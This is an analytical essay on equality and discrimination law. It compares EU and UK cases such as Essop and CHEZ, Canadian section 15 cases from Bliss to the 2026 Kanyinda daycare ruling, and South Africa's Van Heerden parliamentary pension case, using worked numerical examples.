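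Pregnancy makes the pattern even harder to explain. An employer who refuses pregnant applicants uses a one-way proxy, because everyone it refuses for that reason is a woman but most women are not pregnant at any given time. In *Dekker* the Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination. Numbers alone cannot explain why a pregnancy rule is direct discrimination and a residence rule is indirect. Judges do not put it this way, but part of the explanation is probably that a rule that discriminates directly usually has no defence, and few courts want to rule out any defence of limits on welfare or university places.

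Correlation is also a poor guide. Weerts and colleagues illustrate this with records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They use mutual information, a measure that runs from 0 when two variables are unrelated to 1 when they are interchangeable. Virtually everyone recorded as a husband was male and virtually everyone recorded as a wife was female, yet a person's relationship to the householder scores only 0.271 against sex, because the measure averages over all the relationship categories.

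Two criteria that are harmless separately can also combine into an exact proxy. Suppose a school once took only boys and later admitted girls, so that all its former pupils over 50 are men. Neither having attended the school nor being over 50 reveals a person's sex, but the two together do. Software can find such combinations without anyone looking for them, and this possibility was behind later complaints about Facebook job adverts in the Netherlands and France.

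### Electricity meters in Dupnitsa

In a mostly Roma district of Dupnitsa, Bulgaria, the electricity company CHEZ hung meters on poles six or seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at about 1.7 metres, where customers could read them. CHEZ said it did this because of tampering and illegal connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocery shop in the district and was not Roma, complained that she could not check her bills.

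Living in that district was only a partial proxy for being Roma. Some residents were not Roma, and Roma who lived elsewhere had ordinary meters. If direct discrimination required the proxy to correspond exactly to ethnic origin, the claimant could at most have claimed indirect discrimination. The Court of Justice held in 2015 that the practice would be direct discrimination if CHEZ had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the inhabitants. It also held that a neighbour who was not Roma could complain if she suffered the same treatment.

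The court left the finding of fact to a Bulgarian judge but indicated what evidence would matter. CHEZ had attributed most of the tampering to Roma, which suggested that it relied on a stereotype. When asked to document the damage, it said the damage was common knowledge. It also applied the measure to everyone in the district, whether or not they had tampered, and kept it in place for many years. If the judge found that ethnicity was not the reason for the practice, it could still be indirect discrimination, and CHEZ would have to show that it could not protect the network by a less humiliating method.

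A claimant can prove direct discrimination in two ways, and UKSC Blog's *Case Comment* finds both in the opinions of Lord Mance and Lord Clarke in the JFS case. The claimant can show either that the criterion is inherently discriminatory, whatever the motive, or that the protected characteristic influenced the decision-maker. Under *James*, a good motive is no defence, but a claimant may still use the defendant's reasoning as proof. Mr James did not need to prove what Eastleigh's councillors were thinking, whereas Mrs Nikolova's claim of direct discrimination depended on CHEZ's reasons.

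EU judges have also extended the idea of an inherently discriminatory criterion to criteria that do not exactly match a protected characteristic. In *WABE* the Court of Justice considered bans on political, philosophical and religious signs at work. It held that a ban on all visible signs was not direct discrimination, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on large, conspicuous signs might be, because some religions require a head covering. Weerts and colleagues note that people may also wear a large sign for political reasons, so this criterion does not exactly match religion.

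In *Jyske Finans*, by contrast, the court refused to treat a person's country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin. A Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity that it did not require from people born in Denmark. The EU test of an "inextricable link" between proxy and characteristic is evidently broader than the British one but less predictable, which defenders of formal equality will count as a drawback.

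### The Core Skills Assessment

None of these routes much helped the staff in the UK Supreme Court's *Essop and others v Home Office* (2017). The Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration and policing, required employees to pass a Core Skills Assessment before they could be promoted to certain grades. The test was the same for every post. Mr Essop, an immigration officer since 1995, was the lead claimant in a group of 49 who had failed it.

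In 2010 occupational psychologists whom the Home Office had commissioned compared the results:

| Group | Pass rate relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
| Black and minority ethnic candidates | 40.3% of the white rate |
| Candidates aged 35 or older | 37.4% of the rate for younger candidates |

These are ratios, so if half of the white candidates had passed, about a fifth of the minority candidates would have. The likelihood that either gap arose by chance was 0.1 per cent, but nobody knew why the gaps existed.

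Every candidate had to pass the same test, and nobody had shown that the Home Office wanted minority candidates to fail. Failing was a very partial proxy for race, because some members of every group passed and others failed. The claimants therefore relied on indirect discrimination. Under the Equality Act 2010, they had to show that the test put both their group and each of them personally at a particular disadvantage.

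The Home Office argued that the claimants also had to prove why their group did worse. An employment judge accepted this argument, an appeal judge rejected it, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office. The Supreme Court then ruled unanimously for the claimants.

Lady Hale reasoned that Parliament and the EU had changed the definition of indirect discrimination repeatedly since 1975, but no version had expressly required an explanation of the disadvantage. The explanation is often obvious. Women are on average shorter than men, so a high minimum height will exclude more of them. But in chess, Lady Hale's other example, women have on average achieved lower grades than men and there is no generally accepted explanation. A job that required a high chess grade would still put women at a disadvantage.

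She also contrasted the causal links in the two kinds of claim. In direct discrimination, the protected characteristic must cause the worse treatment, whereas in indirect discrimination the requirement must cause the disadvantage, for both the group and the individual. If claimants had to show that race itself explained the exam results, they would have to prove something close to direct discrimination.

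The reason for a group's difficulty may be well outside the employer's control. It may be physical, such as strength, or social, such as the expectation that women will do more of the caring at home. It may also be another rule, as in the earlier case of *Homer*, where two rules blocked a police employee only in combination. He was 61 and needed a law degree to reach the top pay grade, but he could not finish a part-time degree before he was due to retire at 65.

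Lady Hale wrote that the ban on direct discrimination aims at equality of treatment, while the ban on indirect discrimination assumes equal treatment and aims at a level playing field. She added that the ban on indirect discrimination aims at equality of results when there is no justification. That goes beyond formal equality, and critics object for the same reason to the American doctrine of disparate impact, which has become an issue in the dispute over Colorado's AI law. But the court did not require equal pass rates, and the Home Office could have justified keeping an unequal test by showing that it needed one.

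### Proof, pools and justification

Mr Essop's group had unusually good evidence because the Home Office had paid for it. A worker at a small firm may have too few colleagues to produce any statistics. Even in *Essop*, the psychologists combined all non-white candidates into one group to make the figures more reliable, although they had a more detailed breakdown. Combining groups can hide a disadvantage that affects only one of them. The employment tribunal did not decide whether combining the candidates was appropriate.

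EU law has no standard threshold either. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, what evidence to accept and how large a disparity must be. They think this flexibility is deliberate and mostly useful, but warn that it could let would-be discriminators choose whichever measure suits them.

The choice of comparison pool can decide a case, as the other appeal in *Essop* shows. Mr Naeem was an imam who worked as a prison chaplain. Before 2002 the Prison Service hired Muslim chaplains only by the session, because it thought it had too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries. Pay rose with length of service, and when he joined the salaried staff in 2004 it took 17 years to get from the bottom of the pay scale to the top. In April 2011 Muslim chaplains earned £31,847 on average, £1,964 less than Christian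 chaplains.

The pay scale disadvantages Muslims if the pool is all chaplains, but not if it is only those who joined since 2002, because a Christian and a Muslim who started on the same day with the same appraisals earned the same. The Employment Appeal Tribunal chose the smaller pool and found no discrimination, applying formal equality to chaplains with equal service. But the smaller pool leaves out the people who benefited from the old hiring policy. The Supreme Court used the full pool, since the pay scale applied to all chaplains.

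Mr Naeem won the argument about disadvantage but still lost the case, because the court let stand the original tribunal's finding that the pay scheme was justified. The Prison Service was already shortening the pay scale, which takes time. *Patmalniece* ended in much the same way.

Justifying a rule requires more than a sensible reason for having it. In a note on a 2013 welfare case, the New Law Journal's *Discrimination* (2013) states that when discrimination is indirect, the defendant must justify the disparate impact. A prison service can easily explain why it rewards experience, but it is harder to explain why the full reward should take 17 years to reach, or why Muslim chaplains should be disadvantaged by a policy that kept them off the salaried staff.

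No court decided whether the Core Skills Assessment was justified. Garden Court Chambers' *Essop and others v Home Office*, an account from the claimants' side, reports that the case settled for over £1 million three days into the hearing. The Home Office used the test from 2007 to 2013. Its own diversity data showed the gaps from 2008, but the reason for them remained unknown.

### Is an effects test necessary?

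A defender of formal equality can reply that *Essop* did not need an effects test. If the exam had nothing to do with the job, it treated equally able candidates differently for an irrelevant reason. Aristotle objected to giving the best flutes to the well-born on the same ground. On this view, the Home Office wronged every capable candidate who failed, white or black, and the statistics merely drew attention to the problem. The facts give this reply some support. According to Garden Court Chambers, the test did not correlate with the specific job, and many of those who failed were already doing it well on temporary promotion.

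But this reply goes further than the law does. An employer who promotes only opera lovers treats equally able clerks differently, and discrimination law does not generally forbid it. A formalist who condemns the exam without looking at its effects on groups has to object to every irrelevant criterion in every workplace, and somebody would have to police them all. Indirect discrimination law is less intrusive in this respect, because an employer has to defend a criterion only if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage.

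The reply also becomes weaker when the exam does predict something relevant. Suppose 100 white and 100 black candidates sit a test, and 60 in each group could do the job well:

| | White candidates | Black candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Capable candidates who pass | 48 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Other candidates who pass | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |
| Total who pass | 56 of 100 | 32 of 100 |

Of the 88 people who pass, 78 (89 per cent) are capable. Of the 112 who fail, only 42 (38 per cent) are. The employer can therefore truthfully say that the test predicts performance. Yet a capable white candidate has an 80 per cent chance of passing, while a capable black candidate has a 50 per cent chance. The formalist can object to this by making ability, rather than the exam score, the standard of likeness. But nobody can observe ability directly at the time of the exam, so the formalist needs the group figures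 to find the unequal treatment. The first sign of it is the gap between the 56 white candidates who pass and the 32 black candidates who do.

Now suppose the test is perfect, passing everyone who is capable and nobody else. Sixty white candidates pass but only 30 black candidates do, because the employer gave the black candidates less training. A formalist can object to the unequal training but not to the exam. In an indirect discrimination claim, the employer would still have to justify using the exam. Its accuracy is strong evidence of justification, but the employer might lose if it could teach the missing skill in a fortnight after promotion. Unlike the formalist's reply, the effects test covers disadvantages that an accurate test carries forward.

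Car insurance raises the opposite problem, because the law forbids insurers from using a relevant criterion. Women tend to drive more safely than men and make fewer claims, so sex helps insurers predict costs. In *Test-Achats* the Court of Justice nevertheless ruled that insurers could not use sex to set premiums. A formalist who cares about individuals should welcome the ruling, since a careful man no longer pays more because other men crash. But it means that formal equality in law forbids some relevant distinctions as well as irrelevant ones.

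Weerts and colleagues describe how an insurer might then use part-time work as a proxy for sex. It could be predictive largely because more part-time workers are women. Some men also work part-time and many women do not, so the proxy is only partial, and a claim would normally be for indirect discrimination. The insurer can therefore offer statistics to justify charging full-time workers more, even though much the same statistics, however accurate, could not be used to defend charging men more.

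## Pregnancy benefits, citizenship and daycare in Canada: how a court replaced the likeness test

In *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a pregnant woman is direct sex discrimination, a view that Canada's highest court had rejected twelve years earlier. Stella Bliss lost her job while pregnant. A few days after giving birth, she was ready to work again but found no job, so she claimed ordinary unemployment benefit. She had worked long enough to qualify for it, though not for maternity benefit, which had stricter conditions. But section 46 of the Unemployment Insurance Act 1971 barred women from ordinary benefit for about 15 weeks around a birth, even if they were available for work.

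An umpire, who heard benefit appeals, ruled that section 46 breached the Canadian Bill of Rights, a 1960 statute guaranteeing equality before the law. The government then won in the Federal Court of Appeal (*Attorney General of Canada v. Stella Bliss*, 1977) and again in the Supreme Court of Canada (*Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada*, 1978, usually cited as 1979). The judges reasoned that section 46 treated Ms Bliss differently because she was pregnant, not because she was a woman. They attributed any inequality between the sexes in this area to nature rather than legislation.

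The US Supreme Court had reasoned in the same way in *Geduldig v. Aiello* (1974). California insured workers against disabilities that kept them from working, but excluded normal pregnancy. The majority divided the workers into pregnant women and non-pregnant persons. Because the second group included both sexes, the majority saw no discrimination between men and women. Congress later amended the employment discrimination statute to cover pregnancy, but *Geduldig* still applies under the US Constitution, and the court relied on it in its 2022 abortion ruling, *Dobbs*.

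### How the comparison decided the result

Ms Bliss had several possible comparators, each with the same employment record and each looking for work:

| Comparator | Receives ordinary benefit? | What differs from Ms Bliss |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who has not recently been pregnant | Yes | Pregnancy |
| A man | Yes | Sex and pregnancy |
| Another woman who has just given birth | No | Nothing relevant |

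The court's reasoning amounts to two comparisons. The first is between Ms Bliss and the woman in the first row, who is not pregnant and receives the benefit. The second is between that woman and the man, who also receives it. Pregnancy, rather than sex, therefore seems to explain the whole difference.

Each comparison is accurate, but the method could never have detected sex discrimination here. To separate the effect of sex from that of pregnancy, we would need to compare Ms Bliss with a man who had just given birth. Lord Goff's "but for" test avoids this problem by letting pregnancy vary along with sex. If Ms Bliss had been a man, she could not have given birth, so section 46 could not have applied to her and she would have won.

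Counting people does not settle the matter either. Suppose 600 men and 400 women qualify for ordinary benefit, and ten of the women have just given birth. The government refuses those ten and pays everyone else. Ms Bliss's lawyers could point out that all ten people refused are women, and the government could reply that 390 of the 990 people paid are women too. The comparison in the third row of the table is worse still, because under it, any mistreatment of new mothers would be excused if it applied to all of them.

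The best defence of section 46 is that few women can start a job within days of giving birth, and that Parliament had created a separate benefit for that period. But Ms Bliss was available for work and did not qualify for that benefit. Her case should trouble anyone who believes, as many defenders of formal equality do, that the law should treat people as individuals.

Her defeat unexpectedly led feminist and civil liberties groups to take up the issue politically, as Pal and Morton (1986) describe in their article on the case, *Bliss v. Attorney General of Canada*. The groups won changes to unemployment insurance and a much broader equality clause in the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the constitutional bill of rights adopted in 1982. Section 15(1) promises equality before and under the law, and equal protection and benefit of the law, without discrimination.

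The Supreme Court of Canada abandoned *Bliss* in *Brooks, Allen and Dixon et al. v. Canada Safeway Ltd* (1989), a case under provincial human rights law. Safeway, a supermarket chain, had an insurance plan that replaced the pay of employees who were off work because of accident or sickness. But a pregnant employee could claim nothing for 17 weeks around the birth, even for an unrelated illness. If she and a male colleague each broke a leg during those weeks, only he received weekly payments.

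That part of the plan failed even a narrow test of treating likes alike. But, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database, the court would have found discrimination even if the plan had covered unrelated illnesses, because it still singled out pregnancy among health-related reasons for missing work. Safeway argued that its plan was merely underinclusive, meaning it helped some people without harming the rest. Chief Justice Brian Dickson answered that underinclusion may be "simply a backhanded way of permitting discrimination".

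Dickson still compared people, but he compared pregnant employees with other employees who were absent for health reasons instead of with everyone who was not pregnant. A defender of formal equality can therefore claim *Brooks* as a success, since treating likes alike gave the right answer once the court chose a better standard of likeness. But the principle did not require the judges in *Bliss* to choose that standard.

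### Andrews and the end of "similarly situated"

Three months before *Brooks*, the court decided its first case under section 15. Mark Andrews, a British subject living permanently in Canada, met every requirement for practising law in British Columbia except Canadian citizenship. The province's Court of Appeal had applied the "similarly situated" test and ruled in his favour.

In *Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia* (1989), Justice William McIntyre traced that test to Aristotle and rejected it as seriously deficient. Taken literally, he wrote, it could justify Hitler's Nuremberg laws, because they treated all Jews alike, and the American doctrine of "separate but equal", under which states segregated black people from white people. He used *Bliss* as his Canadian example. The test requires only that a law apply equally to everyone in a category, so a law can pass even if the category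 is badly drawn.

As Westen had argued, the test needs a standard of relevance from outside itself. A defender who replies that the Nuremberg laws fail the test, because being Jewish is irrelevant to whether someone should have a citizen's rights, is relying on such a standard. Unlike Westen, McIntyre wanted to keep the idea of equality and give it more content.

McIntyre's replacement for the likeness test starts from a law's effects. His judgment, excerpted in *Andrews v British Columbia*, a digest of the case, defines discrimination as a distinction, intentional or not, that is based on personal characteristics and either burdens an individual or group in ways that others escape or limits their access to advantages that others enjoy. The characteristic must be one that section 15 lists, such as race, sex or disability, or one analogous to those. The court accepted non-citizenship as analogous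 because non-citizens lack political power and cannot change their status at will.

Andrews won, but McIntyre would have ruled against him. Section 1 of the Charter lets a government limit a right if the limit can be justified in a free and democratic society, and McIntyre thought it was reasonable to require lawyers to be citizens. A majority of the judges adopted his account of equality but disagreed that the requirement was justified. They could see little connection between citizenship and being a competent or committed lawyer, which is much the same point Aristotle made about flute players.

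Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Sheppard's *Recognition of the Disadvantaging of Women* (1989) welcomed the rejection of equality as sameness of treatment. The Ontario Court of Appeal remarked that section 15 had "just put on a new set of clothes", and Elliott asked, in the subtitle of *Comment on Andrews v. Law Society of British Columbia and Section 15(1)*, whether these were the emperor's new clothes. Critics at the time also objected that unelected judges, who have limited information and hear arguments from two opposing sides, are badly placed to define equality. *Substantive Equality*, a later essay from Advocates for the Rule of Law, accepts the result in *Andrews* but blames its reasoning for starting a "mess" in the cases that followed.

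The worry that McIntyre's test lacks substance is fair. The test depends on knowing who is at a disadvantage and whether a law adds to it, and people can disagree about that just as they disagree about who is alike. The new test does require judges to address a law's consequences for people, which *Bliss* had let them avoid, but it gives them little guidance on what to measure those consequences against.

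### The present test, and what counts as proof

The court has revised its approach several times since *Andrews*. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Quebec (Attorney General) v. Kanyinda* (2026), the judges agreed that a claimant has to show two things:

1. The law or government action creates a distinction based on a listed or analogous ground, either on its face or in its impact.
2. The distinction imposes a burden or withholds a benefit in a way that reinforces, perpetuates or worsens a disadvantage.

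The government can then try to justify the law under section 1. It must show that the law has a pressing and substantial objective, is rationally connected to it, impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and has benefits that outweigh its harms.

A case about forest firefighters illustrates the first step. British Columbia introduced an aerobic fitness standard, and a woman who had done the job successfully for three years lost it when she could not meet the standard. The province applied the same standard to everyone, but 65 to 70 per cent of male applicants passed the fitness tests on their first attempts, compared with only 35 per cent of female applicants.

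The second step can defeat a claim even when a rule explicitly mentions sex. In *Weatherall* (1993), a male prisoner complained that female guards could frisk him, while male guards could not frisk female prisoners. The court found no discrimination, citing the history of male violence against women and the greater effect of such searches on female prisoners. He would have had a strong case under a symmetric rule, but this test is asymmetric because the result depends on whether a distinction adds to a group's existing disadvantage.

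*Fraser v. Canada* (2020) made the first step easier to satisfy. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police let officers reduce their hours by sharing a job, but unlike officers on unpaid leave, they could not buy back full-time pension credit for the hours they gave up. Most of the job-sharers were women, and most of them gave childcare as their reason. The police force argued in effect that the women had chosen part-time work. The majority replied that a rule can still discriminate against people who made a choice because of unequal family responsibilities.

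Justice Rosalie Abella, writing for the majority, said it is useful to have evidence about the group's situation, such as who looks after children, and about the law's results in practice. Claimants should ideally have both, but neither is compulsory. They need not prove that the legislature intended the effect, that every woman suffered it, or why it occurs. Lady Hale took a similar position in *Essop*. Claimants also need not show that the distinction is arbitrary, so the government can rely on a sensible objective only when justifying the law.

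*R. v. Sharma* (2022) made claimants' task harder, at least in practice. Parliament had removed conditional sentences, which offenders serve in the community, for certain offences. Cheyenne Sharma, an Indigenous woman facing prison, argued that this particularly harmed Indigenous offenders because Canadian judges have a special duty to consider alternatives to prison for them. Four judges would have inferred the unequal impact from how the new law and that duty worked together. The five-judge majority wanted evidence that the new law had "created or contributed to" it. They accepted that Canada imprisons Indigenous people at disproportionate rates, but held that a law that leaves an existing gap unchanged does not breach section 15.

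The majority in *Sharma* said that it was clarifying the test, not changing it. Several academics understandably disagreed. Claimants can rely partly on a group's history under *Fraser*, but under *Sharma* that history alone proves nothing about the new law. The two positions are compatible, but a judge still has to decide how much evidence must link the law to the disadvantage, and that question became the main dispute about Quebec's daycare.

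### Who could have a subsidised place

Quebec has subsidised daycare since 1997, partly to help women take paid work. In 2020 a subsidised place cost parents $8.35 a day, while the average unsubsidised place cost $38. The regulation listed eight categories of eligible residents, including citizens, permanent residents, people in Quebec mainly to work, some foreign students and people with refugee status. It left out refugee claimants, who have applied for protection but do not yet have a decision.

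Bijou Cibuabua Kanyinda arrived in Canada from the Democratic Republic of the Congo in October 2018 with three young children and immediately claimed refugee protection. She obtained a work permit and approached three daycare centres, which refused her subsidised places because of her status as a refugee claimant. At average prices, daycare for all three children would have cost $114 a day instead of about $25, before tax credits. Canada accepted her claim in January 2021.

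The rule did not mention sex, and it excluded fathers as well as mothers. Its effect on women depended on who stayed at home when daycare was too expensive. Jill Hanley, a professor of social work, gave evidence from earlier research, interviews and a survey of 325 refugee claimants, about 100 of whom had children under six. A quarter of the unemployed parents in that group said they were not working because childcare cost too much, and every one of those parents was a woman.

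Justice Andromache Karakatsanis, writing for six of the nine judges, found that this was enough for the first step when combined with the well-known fact that women do more childcare. Mothers waiting for a decision rarely had relatives nearby who could help. At the second step, she found that keeping them out of work deprived them of skills, income and future savings, made it harder to learn French and left them isolated. Poverty and insecure immigration status worsened each of these harms.

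Justice Suzanne Côté, the only dissenter, converted the report's percentages into numbers of people. Of the 100 or so parents with children under six, about 62 were not working, so the quarter who blamed the cost of childcare came to only 15 or 16 women. The report also did not say how many of the 62 were women, and she argued that no one could properly compare the sexes without that figure.

She is right to object to the missing figure, but the small number is not a serious problem. Suppose 50 of the 62 unemployed parents were women. If sex made no difference to who blamed childcare costs, the chance that 15 parents picked at random would all be women is about 2 per cent. The result would be weak evidence only if nearly all the unemployed parents were women, which would suggest that something was keeping mothers at home. Hanley's survey could not show how much of that was due to the missing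 subsidy, so the majority relied on the interviews and the wider research on cheap daycare and women's employment.

### Worse off than whom, and since when?

Côté had a deeper objection, which better statistics would not have answered. Quebec created the programme to reduce an inequality between men and women. If it helps some women first, she reasoned, those it leaves out are no worse off than before. These invented employment rates for parents of young children show what is at stake:

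| | Women claiming refuge | Men claiming refuge | Women who are citizens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidised daycare | 30% | 60% | 55% |
| Subsidy that excludes refugee claimants | 30% | 60% | 70% |
| Subsidy that includes them | 45% | 62% | 70% |

Côté's argument rests on comparing the first two rows. The gap between men and women claiming refuge is 30 points in both, so the exclusion has not widened it. The majority's reasoning fits a comparison of the last two rows, where excluding these parents keeps the gap at 30 points when it could have been 17. The women also fall further behind female citizens, from 25 points to 40, but that is a difference between two groups of women. Côté wrote that the regulation distinguished between groups of women by immigration status, not between women and men.

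Côté's argument resembles the one in *Bliss*, with refugee status in place of pregnancy, but it is much stronger because everyone denied benefits in *Bliss* was a woman, while many of the people Quebec excluded were men. Refugee status is at most a partial proxy for a woman's difficulty in finding work. If the law forbade only rules that contain or closely track a protected characteristic, Côté would be right.

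The majority relied on an earlier ruling that a state that provides a benefit must do so without discrimination. On that view, the right baseline is the existing programme rather than no programme. Côté replied that the earlier case concerned deaf patients who needed interpreters to use a health service they were already entitled to, whereas Ms Kanyinda had no such entitlement. Côté warned that the majority's approach would impose an "all or nothing" burden on governments and discourage them from tackling inequality in stages.

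Côté's account is weaker because, as Chief Justice Richard Wagner pointed out, the Quebec government had previously interpreted the same regulation as including refugee claimants. The change moved them from the third row of the table to the second. Côté's argument about money was better. Parents using unsubsidised daycare could claim a tax credit that, on her reading, covered most of the difference. Wagner answered that the credit did not cover all of the difference and that refugee claimants could not receive the credit in advance, which matters to a parent who must pay the daycare centre before starting work.

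### Four routes through one case

The other two judges agreed that Quebec had discriminated, but for different reasons. Wagner would have made refugee claimant status an analogous ground, because claimants face prejudice and cannot choose to change their status. Quebec would then have discriminated directly, and nobody would have needed to count mothers. The Ontario Bar Association's *Intersectionality in Section 15 Discrimination Claims* lists five analogous grounds that the court already recognises, including marital status and sexual orientation. Côté and Justice Malcolm Rowe rejected Wagner's proposal because refugee claimant status is temporary, and the other six judges left the question open.

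Rowe accepted that the rule discriminated by sex but criticised the majority's reasoning. Karakatsanis had considered the women's "intersecting identities and realities", including their immigration status, at both steps. Rowe thought these belonged only in the second step and in the justification. He feared that claimants could otherwise combine sex with any unprotected trait and in effect create a new protected ground. Karakatsanis answered that the distinction must still be based on a protected ground, here sex, even if it harms only some women.

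The judges also divided over Quebec's justification that it wanted to reserve subsidies for people with a sufficient link to the province. Almost half of the claims decided between 2017 and 2020 had failed, so many claimants might have to leave. Karakatsanis replied that temporary workers and foreign students might leave too, yet they could have subsidised places. She found no rational connection between the exclusion and its supposed purpose. Rowe found one, because Quebec had selected those workers and students through its own programmes. But he concluded that the law failed at the final balancing stage, because he thought the harm to mothers was severe and the benefit to Quebec speculative.

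Karakatsanis answered Quebec with an argument about treating likes alike. She considered temporary residence the relevant likeness and asked why the province treated some temporary residents worse than others, while Rowe considered selection by Quebec the relevant difference. *Andrews* removed the "similarly situated" test from the definition of discrimination, but judges still argue about likeness when a government tries to justify a distinction.

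As a remedy, the court read refugee claimants living in Quebec into the list of eligible parents, as the province's Court of Appeal had done. It dropped the Court of Appeal's condition that they hold a work permit, because most of the other categories had no such condition. Côté would have included only claimants with permission to work or study. The order also covers fathers, although the majority had found discrimination against women. A subsidy for mothers alone would have created a new distinction by sex and excluded fathers raising children by themselves.

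### Is the reasoning incoherent?

In *The Supreme Court may have just derailed the entire welfare system*, a *National Post* column published four days after the judgment, Sun (2026) called the ruling evidence of "incoherence" in the court's equality cases. Sun found it hard to see how a ruling about sex could give a benefit to refugee claimants of both sexes. Almost every law affects some groups more than others, so Sun argued that this reading of section 15 makes lawmaking a constant source of litigation. For example, universities that charge foreign students higher fees might face a claim if the fees weigh more heavily on one sex or race.

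Sun is right that the reasoning could apply widely. Rowe similarly observed that people with fewer advantages tend to gain most from social programmes and are hurt most when governments limit them, so many exclusions from welfare will disproportionately hurt some protected group. But Sun goes too far in saying that the court presumes discrimination whenever a law burdens a protected group. The claimants in *Weatherall* and *Sharma* both lost. Foreign students would have to prove that the fees fell disproportionately on one sex or race and worsened its disadvantage, and the government could still justify them.

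Sun proposes that section 15 should forbid only arbitrary distinctions. This is formal equality with a test of relevance, and it has the advantage of leaving most spending decisions to elected politicians. Quebec's rule might still have failed this test, because the majority found no rational connection between excluding refugee claimants and reserving places for people with links to Quebec, which comes close to calling the distinction arbitrary. Sun would presumably agree with Rowe here, since Sun thinks it reasonable to treat people with a proven status differently from those still trying to prove it.

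York University's *Beyond Neutrality* defends the decision, arguing that policies which look neutral can entrench disadvantages for women whom their designers overlooked. St-Hilaire (2026), in *Supreme Court of Canada Rules that Excluding Refugee Claimants from Subsidized Childcare*, praises the majority's attention to the women's full circumstances, but grants that the dissent showed more concern for the programme's finances and more respect for what Quebec had already achieved. That assessment seems fair, since the majority explains why the same refusal disadvantaged mothers more than fathers, and Côté explains why a government might hesitate to start another programme.

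The Asper Centre, a constitutional rights centre, reports that since the ruling an Ontario judge has recognised homelessness as an analogous ground in a dispute over a Waterloo by-law. He drew support from Wagner's opinion, which no other judge had joined, so the case is better evidence of the appeal of Wagner's approach than of how far the majority's reasoning may spread.

Sun wants legislatures to use the Charter's notwithstanding clause, which lets them keep a law in force despite section 15, while St-Hilaire would rather Quebec strengthen its daycare system. Quebec could also try to amend the regulation to withdraw the subsidy from temporary workers and foreign students, which would weaken the majority's main reason for finding the exclusion of refugee claimants irrational. Refugee claimants would then be excluded again, and parents in the other two groups would also lose their subsidized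 places.

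## A parliamentary pension in South Africa: unequal treatment as part of equality

In *Weatherall*, the Canadian court let a prison treat men and women differently because of the history behind the difference. South Africa's Constitutional Court considered a pension scheme that was openly unequal. Between 1994 and 1999, the state paid more into the pensions of members of parliament who arrived after apartheid than into those of members who had sat in the old parliament. Frederik van Heerden, one of the latter, complained of unfair discrimination by race and political affiliation. All eleven judges ruled against him in 2004, though for different reasons.

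### Two pension funds

From 1983 the apartheid parliament had separate chambers for white, coloured and Indian members ("coloured" was the official term for people of mixed ancestry), but none for the black majority. During the negotiations that ended apartheid, members of this parliament worried that a new government might stop paying their pensions. The negotiating parties agreed to create a Closed Pension Fund for them, financed entirely with public money. Nobody who entered parliament later could join.

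Van Heerden had been in parliament since 1987 for the National Party, which governed under apartheid, and he kept his seat in 1994. He therefore belonged both to the Closed Pension Fund and to a new fund that parliament set up in 1998 and backdated to April 1994. Every member paid 7.5 per cent of salary into the new fund, but the employer's contribution varied. The last column gives Van Heerden's own figures for an ordinary member with a pensionable salary of R211,385 a year.

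| Category | Members | Employer's contribution, 1994–99 | Entitlement by June 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | New, under 49 | 17% | R335,000 |
| B | New, 49 or over | 20% | R370,000, or R425,000 for those leaving office in 1999 |
| C | Also in the Closed Pension Fund | 10% | R240,000 |

From May 1999 the employer paid 17 per cent for everyone. Van Heerden had clearly lost money under the earlier rates, but he conceded that members of the old parliament generally remained better off overall. The Closed Pension Fund was nearly three times as generous as the new fund was to category B.

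Van Heerden's better argument was that the state could afford to pay everyone the same. The High Court agreed, partly because nobody had shown that the government needed to give old members less to give new members more. This is a version of the levelling-down objection, since a lower rate for Van Heerden does not by itself make any new member richer. The government answered that it had limited money for politicians' pensions and wanted to spread it fairly. Justice Sandile Ngcobo added that equal contributions would have kept the inequality in place, because the old members had a head start. If one member has a pension worth 300 and another has none, giving each of them 100 leaves the gap at 300.

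### The test for remedial measures

Section 9 of the South African constitution guarantees equality before the law and forbids the state to discriminate unfairly. It presumes that discrimination on a listed ground, such as race, is unfair unless shown to be fair. But section 9(2) allows measures "designed to protect or advance" people disadvantaged by unfair discrimination.

Moseneke (2004), in *Minister of Finance and Other v Van Heerden*, wrote the majority judgment and set out three questions for a court to ask about such a measure:

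1. Does it target people whom unfair discrimination has disadvantaged? An overwhelming majority of the beneficiaries must fit that description, but there can be exceptions.
2. Is it designed to protect or advance them? It must be reasonably likely to do so, and an arbitrary measure or a "naked preference" fails. The government need not prove that the measure is necessary or that no milder one would work.
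3. Does it promote equality? It does not if it abuses power, or if it harms the people it leaves out so severely that it threatens the long-term goal of a non-racial, non-sexist society.

A measure that passes is not unfair discrimination, so the presumption of unfairness does not apply. Moseneke rejected the label "reverse discrimination" and held that remedial measures are part of the constitution's idea of equality rather than an exception to it. He reasoned that a constitution could not sensibly authorise these measures and also presume them unfair.

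Judges who regard a preference as an exception to equal treatment tend to read it narrowly and make its defender justify it. On the South African view, the preference is part of equality, and its defender has to show only that it falls under section 9(2).

Moseneke found that the pension scheme did. It used three signs of need: whether members lacked a pension from the old parliament, whether they were close to retirement, and whether they left office in 1999 and so stopped building up benefits. The scheme also lasted only five years.

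### The 53 white newcomers

Justice Yvonne Mokgoro accepted the three questions but thought the scheme failed the first. Of the 251 members first elected to the national legislature in 1994, 53 were white. At most 79 per cent of the beneficiaries had therefore been excluded because of their race, and the figure was probably lower, because apartheid law had allowed some of the non-white members to sit in the coloured and Indian chambers.

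The majority relied on a pensions official's uncontested evidence that race, political affiliation or both had excluded the overwhelming majority of newcomers. Mokgoro replied that white opponents of apartheid had chosen to stay out of parliament, whereas black people had no choice. She respected their choice, but nobody had shown how many of the 53 had made it. Someone who first stood for a right-wing party in 1994 would also have received the higher rate.

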